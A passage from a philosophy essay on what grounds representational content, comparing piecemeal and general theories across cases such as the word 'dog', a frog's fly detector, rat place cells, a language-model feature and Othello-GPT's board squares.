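The criteria work better as a checklist, and for Othello-GPT we can reasonably settle the choices they leave open. We can take the task from the training objective, use the rules to work out which moves should change, and list most of the other properties to control for. None of this requires a view about how the word "Mars" refers to Mars. The criteria are much harder to apply to a language model, because developers train it in several stages with different objectives and there is no complete list of the properties it might track. Researchers therefore have to decide what the model's task is and which rival contents to take seriously, and theories of content differ on such questions.

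Even if a direction in Othello-GPT passed every test, that would not fully explain why it represents C4. The random games had no physical board, so no disc on C4 ever caused anything, and we can reassign the tokens much as we could reassign the number symbols in the adding network. Reflecting the board in the diagonal through D4 and E5 swaps C4 with D3 and C5 with E3, but leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged. The direction would therefore pass Harding's tests just as well as a representation of D3, and only people's use of the token "C4" determines which of the two squares it represents.

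## What the cases share, and whether separate explanations need a common principle

For each of the eight cases, someone has proposed a fact that could give the vehicle its content. The table compares the most promising proposals, several of which are still disputed.

| Case | Proposed base fact | Does the represented thing appear in it? | How far does the pattern extend? | What counts as misrepresentation? |
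| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the name "Genf" | a chain of speakers that leads back to the people who named Geneva | yes | to most names of people and places, but not to "seven" or "I" | saying something false of Geneva |
| the word "dog" | a law about when people accept sentences such as "That's a dog" | only the clear cases | each word needs its own law | calling a cat a dog |
| the belief that Mars rotates | an inner sentence, stored as a belief and built from words with their own base facts | only if the base fact for "Mars" includes Mars | to every sentence built from the same words | storing the sentence when Mars does not rotate |
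| the plus sign | a procedure for adding columns of digits | no | other signs need other procedures | a slip in the procedure, such as forgetting to carry |
| the frog's fly detector | natural selection favoured the cells' response to small dark moving things | yes | to other simple perceptual states | firing when no such thing is there |
| the rat's place cells | correlations with places, and connections that match distances, explain how the rat finds food | yes | to every place cell, and to many other systems | connections that do not match the distances |
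| the feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" | text about the bridge activates it, and strengthening it produces more such text | only by way of text and pictures | the tests suit every feature, but the results vary | unsettled |
| the Othello square C4 | activations carry information about C4, which the network uses to predict moves | yes, as a position in a game | to all 64 squares | activations that indicate the wrong owner and so produce a wrong move |

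In each row, a different base fact would have meant a different content, so these proposals explain more than Tarski's list does.

The proposals differ most in whether the base fact includes the represented thing, and this affects how far they extend to other cases. The explanation of one place cell also works for the next, because we can put a different location into the same formula. The explanation of one belief extends to others because sentences have parts we can rearrange. The base facts for "dog" and the plus sign have neither advantage, so we can learn little from them about other words. The proposals also differ in their standard of correctness, which comes from evolution for the frog and from the training task for the Othello network. For the bridge feature, nobody has settled which activations are mistakes.

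There are four reasons to think something would still be missing even if all eight explanations were right. Some count only against a mere list, which pairs vehicles with contents but gives no base facts. Others also count against a piecemeal account.

### One law of representing, or one for each content

If Fred is handsome because of his symmetrical features and deep green eyes, then anyone with a similar face is handsome for the same reason. Rosen (2010), in *Metaphysical Dependence*, uses this example to support a general principle about grounding. For properties it comes to this:

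*If a is F because a is G, then anything that is G is F for that reason.*

Rosen can think of no likely counterexample to the principle. If it is correct, no explanation of a content can apply to just one vehicle. Suppose "dog" means DOG because it is used in a certain way. Any other word used in that way must then also mean DOG, for the same reason.

A piecemeal theorist can accept this. In the principle, F is the property of meaning DOG, not the property of meaning something. So the principle implies a law that covers every word that means DOG, including the Portuguese "cão", but it leaves open whether the law for words that mean MARS is similar. In a similar example from Rosen, one ball is blue because it is cerulean and another because it is cobalt blue, so "What makes it blue?" has a different answer for each ball.

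The principle does exclude some cheap explanations. Fodor once said that he wanted only sufficient conditions for one thing to be about another, stated in non-semantic terms. Stich (1992), in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?*, replies that these are too easy to supply:

*If x is Fodor's most recent utterance of "Maria Callas", then x represents Maria Callas.*

If something is Fodor's most recent utterance of "Maria Callas", then it presumably represents the singer, and this condition doesn't mention meaning or reference. But Fodor could have used those sounds as the name of a cat, and then his most recent utterance of them would have represented the cat. So being his most recent utterance of "Maria Callas" is not what makes it represent the singer. Stich offers to produce as many more such conditions as anyone wants, but a long list of them would be no better than Tarski's list.

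Louis deRosset has proposed a more demanding test of generality, which could cause serious trouble for a piecemeal theorist. Miller (2023) explains it with an example in *Essentialist Non-Reductivism*. Suppose someone says that Rachel is a licensed New York attorney because she passed the bar exam. We test this explanation by replacing her name with a variable and asking whether everyone who passes the exam is an attorney. Mike, who never went to law school, passes the exam when he takes it for other people, but he is not an attorney, so the explanation needs a further condition about law school.

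The test requires us to replace every name in the explanation, including any that occurs only in the fact we are explaining. Let U₁ be the base fact for the word "Mars", and suppose that U₁ is about how people use the word and does not involve the planet. The claim to test is that "Mars" refers to Mars because "Mars" has U₁. If we replace the word with *x* and the planet with *y*, we get:

*For all x and y, if x has U₁, then x refers to y.*

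Since "Mars" has U₁, it would follow that "Mars" refers to Venus, Napoleon and everything else. Miller derives a similar absurdity in biology. If we explain why a process occurs in living cells by citing physical facts, without mentioning the process itself, the test implies that everything, including film premieres, occurs in living cells.

We could pass the test by including Mars in the base fact. The base fact could be that a chain of speakers connects the word with the planet. The generalisation would then be "if such a chain connects *x* with *y*, then *x* refers to *y*", which may well be true. This law is relational, so if deRosset's test is right, base facts for names must be relations to what the names stand for. That still wouldn't give us a single relation R, because the law states only a sufficient condition, and "seven" could refer to the number seven by meeting a different one.

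Horwich has a way to avoid even this result. Miller points out that we could also pass the test by adding a linking fact to the grounds, in this case that having U₁ constitutes referring to Mars. A naturalist can't do that, because the linking fact is semantic. Miller instead treats the link as a truth about the essence of the things involved, which helps make the generalisation true without being one of the grounds. This suits Horwich, who identifies meaning DOG with having a certain use. The test is therefore a serious problem only for a piecemeal theorist who rejects such identities.

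A piecemeal theorist could also deny that grounding is general. *Kind‐Dependent Grounding* (2018) rejects even the weaker principle that if one thing is F because it is G, then everything that is G is F. On this view, the same pattern of firing could represent one thing in a frog and another in a machine. But we could allow this and still keep the principle, by including the kind of system in the fact that grounds the content.

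Even a single law covering all representation might not explain what representation is. Rosen considers moral philosophers who think that rightness is indefinable, but that every right act is right because it produces the most happiness. On their view, this law is general, but nothing in the nature of rightness or of happiness explains it. Rosen tentatively concludes that we can't rule out laws of this kind. A naturalist could therefore find such a law for representation and still wonder why it holds.

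### Jade, clocks and the nature of reference

In *Troubles for Content II*, Greenberg (2014) argues that we should not be satisfied with even an accurate list of grounds. One act is wrong because it is torturing a cat for fun, and other acts are wrong for other reasons, but someone who knew all these reasons might still not know what wrongness is. Knowing what something is also usually helps us understand its grounds. For example, whether a killing is a regicide depends partly on complex social facts. This would be mysterious if we did not know that a regicide is the killing of a king, and that being a king depends on one's relations to other people.

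Greenberg applies this to Horwich, who holds that meaning in general has no underlying nature and that each word's meaning consists in its own basic use. Yet on Horwich's account, every word gets its meaning in the same way, from whichever fact about its use explains the rest of its use. Every word can also get its meaning in a second way, since people who know too little to follow its basic use can defer to those who do follow it. If the meanings of "dog" and "electron" had nothing in common, it would be odd for both to have the same two kinds of ground.

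This objection applies to piecemeal accounts as well as lists, because Horwich provides base facts, or at least a method for finding them. His best reply is probably that meanings have a common role. We speak of a word's meaning to explain how people use the word, so we should expect each meaning to be whatever best explains the word's use. But this is a general claim about meaning, and it concedes part of what Greenberg wanted, even though Horwich can make it without relating words to things.

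Greenberg describes three forms that the general truth about content might take:

- Having content might be like being jade. Two different minerals go by that name, and there is no more to being jade than being one or the other.
- It might be like being a certain shade of blue. Two surfaces can reflect light in very different ways and still be the same shade, perhaps because people respond to them in the same way.
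- It might be like having an obligation. One person has an obligation because she swore an oath, another because he accepted the benefits of a practice. Perhaps nobody can say completely what an obligation is, but we do not conclude that the word has two meanings.

If content is like jade, which is two different minerals, theorists of content have been studying several subjects under one name. Greenberg thinks this would be a major discovery, and that most of these theorists did not see their work this way.

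The example of clocks suggests why different base facts need not have this result. A sundial, a pendulum clock and a quartz watch work in different ways, but all are clocks because they do the same job. Moore gives an account of this kind for reference. It begins by separating the question of why a particular term refers to one thing and not another from the question of what reference is.

Suppose someone on a beach points to a distant light and says "That's a lighthouse". The word "that" refers to the source of the light and not to the mountains behind it, because the speaker is looking at the source and wants others to notice it. This explains what the word refers to without a theory of reference, and it need not resemble the explanation of why "Kilimanjaro" refers to Kilimanjaro. Moore claims that whenever a term refers to an object, it bears some non-semantic relation to that object alone,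 and that this relation explains why the term refers to it.

According to Moore, these relations all count as reference because each explains why the truth of certain sentences depends on one particular object. The truth of "That's a lighthouse" depends on what the source of the light is like, not on the mountains. Moore argues that this account isn't circular, even though it explains truth by reference and then describes reference by its contribution to truth. The separate relations settle which objects a sentence's terms refer to, and once we know that, we can explain the sentence's truth conditions. We need the general description only to say why all of these relations are cases of reference.

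This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, and it gives reference more unity than jade has. But Moore's account is not piecemeal in the way Horwich's is, because for Moore every base fact is a relation between a term and its object, and so always involves the object. Moore's account is in effect a pluralism with as many relations as the terms require.

Moore's claim that there is always such a relation is also hard to establish. Moore discusses an objection from Robert Brandom about the number *i*, which mathematicians introduce as a square root of −1. The two square roots of −1 have the same structural properties, so nothing about how people use "*i*" seems to explain why it refers to one and not the other. The reflected Othello board raised a similar problem, but there people's use of the token "C4" could settle which square it stood for. Moore treats the objection as a curiosity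 that depends on controversial views about numbers. That may be fair, but Moore's answer to the sceptic about the plus sign is also brief. Moore appeals in a note to the possibility that meaning is real but irreducible, which does not identify the relation between "+" and addition that Moore's thesis requires.

Even if Moore is right about names, the job of reference is to help determine when sentences are true, and the frog has no sentences. To cover every case in the table, we would need a broader job, such as determining when a vehicle is accurate. Greenberg suggests a view that is broader in this way, on which having a concept means being answerable to the standards that belong to it. A person who defers to experts is answerable to the experts' standards, and Greenberg notes that Millikan's theory could be a version of this view in which the standards come from evolution. We could perhaps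 add that the Othello network is answerable to the rules of the game.

The general claim about standards would explain why all these vehicles represent, but not what makes each vehicle answerable to its own standard. A piecemeal account could explain that, though it would be incomplete without the general claim. The general claim does not supply a natural relation R, and Greenberg allows that the standards themselves may not be explainable in more basic terms.

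Evidence also suggests that ordinary concepts are less unified than philosophers expect. Stich describes psychological research, begun by Eleanor Rosch, suggesting that people classify things by their similarity to typical examples. They count emus as birds, for example, although emus neither fly nor sing. Our concept of representation may work the same way, with words and maps as typical cases and the frog's cells as a borderline one. This was only a guess, since in 1992 Stich knew of no systematic study of how people classify beliefs and desires. Even if the guess is right, it describes our concept of representation rather than what the frog's cells and words have in common.

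### Predicting what a new vehicle represents

A general theory of representation should let us predict what a new vehicle represents, much as atomic theory lets chemists predict the valence of a new element. If the theory identifies representation with some relation R, the vehicle's content is whatever it bears R to. A list of cases can't give us such predictions. As Pruss argued, we can't extend a list to new languages unless we already understand what its entries have in common.

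A piecemeal account can make some predictions:

- Given base facts for "Venus" and "rotates", it predicts the content of "Venus rotates" before anyone has said it.
- If researchers had found directions for 63 of the Othello squares, they could predict what the direction for the last one should do, and test it by changing the activations.
- A newly found place cell might respond to no place the rat has visited, but its connections to other cells could still indicate which place it represents.
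- When parents name a baby, we can predict that people who pick up the name from them will use it to refer to that child.

There are also clear failures. If a foreign word has a use that none of our words has, Horwich's method gives us the law governing its use but not what it is true of. Researchers can't suggest a label for a language model's feature until they have looked at what activates it or what it does. If biologists discovered a new kind of detector in a salamander, they might be able to predict when it would fire, but they would have to choose between Neander's principle and Millikan's before they could predict its content.

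Moore thinks a pluralist should look for principles of intermediate scope, such as one covering all numerals or all words like "that". Such principles let us predict what a new term of a familiar kind refers to, and they would account for most of the successes above. But in three of the four successes the formula has a place for the represented thing, so those three favour pluralism for names, place cells and board squares. The fourth, the prediction about "Venus rotates", depends on how the sentence is built. An account with a wholly separate base fact for every content would have predicted none of the four.

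This is a disadvantage of piecemeal accounts, and it is greatest for single words. But existing general theories are not obviously better off. Fodor's theory of asymmetric dependence is among the best-known attempts to find R, but Trogdon points out that Fodor meant it to provide only a sufficient condition. It is therefore no objection that the theory doesn't cover logical concepts such as AND, or concepts of things that do not exist, but it also doesn't predict what those concepts represent. Even to apply it to RABBIT, we would have to know whether hares would still activate the concept if rabbits did not. Fodor did not think it was his job to show that such claims are true, and wrote that in this context "I get to stipulate the counterfactuals". Stipulating them is reasonable if the aim is to show how a physical state could have a content, but it doesn't help us find out what a particular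 state represents.

### Whether content is real without a general theory

Fodor held that if aboutness is real, it must really be something else, and he thought much more than prediction was at stake. He wrote that if our ordinary psychology of beliefs and desires collapsed, it would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". Eight separate explanations would do little to address that worry if only a successful general theory could prevent the collapse.

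Stich and Laurence (1994), in *Intentionality and Naturalism*, argue that the worry about naturalising content is confused. For the worry to make sense, failure to naturalise content would have to imply that nothing has content, or something nearly as bad, such as that beliefs never cause actions, and there would have to be some reason to think that we will fail. They go through the main proposals for what "naturalising" means and find none that meets both conditions.

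If naturalising content means defining it in non-semantic terms, we may well fail, but that would not show that content doesn't exist. Philosophers have not managed to define "pig" either, and pigs exist. Naturalising might instead mean discovering an essence, as chemists did for water. Stich and Laurence reply that nobody expects to find such an essence for couches, wars or famines, all of which exist.

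Fodor also suggested that content must at least supervene on something else. If this means that two people who are physically alike inside must have the same beliefs, it is probably false, but again it doesn't matter. A perfect copy of a Picasso is physically just like the original but is not a Picasso, because Picasso did not make it. It does not follow that there are no genuine Picassos or that they have no effects, since an original Picasso sculpture could kill someone by falling on him.

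Stich and Laurence then consider the broadest version, on which two things in the same world that share all their non-semantic properties must also share their semantic ones. This time it would be a disaster if the claim were false, but it cannot be false. Two things that shared every non-semantic property, including location and history, would be one thing, and one thing cannot both have and lack a particular content.

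The last argument works, but it also shows that this kind of supervenience requires little, since it would hold even if content had nothing to do with any natural fact. Stich and Laurence accept that there could be a world exactly like ours in every non-semantic respect in which former vice president Dan Quayle has no thoughts. They are right that this would not show that the real Quayle had none. But if such a world is possible, the natural facts do not explain why he has thoughts in ours, and a naturalist can't dismiss that problem so easily.

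Fodor's worry has some force when it concerns grounding, which is not among the proposals that Stich and Laurence survey. Horwich's argument that meaning helps to cause speech gives us a reason to look for a natural basis for each content, but not to expect these bases to be alike. So even the best form of Fodor's worry counts only against a list that gives no base facts.

For each content, Boghossian wants naturalists to find a physical property that we can recognise as sufficient for it. These properties could differ from one content to the next, so this demand does not require a single relation either. But a piecemeal theorist has trouble showing how we could recognise that a property is sufficient. Horwich admits that even if he found the right law for "dog", he could not explain why it constitutes that meaning and not a slightly different one. A theory with a relation R might do better,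 because the base fact would include dogs themselves, which would help us understand why the word was about them. The frog example suggests we should not expect too much from this, since flies, food and small dark moving things are all part of the natural facts about its brain.
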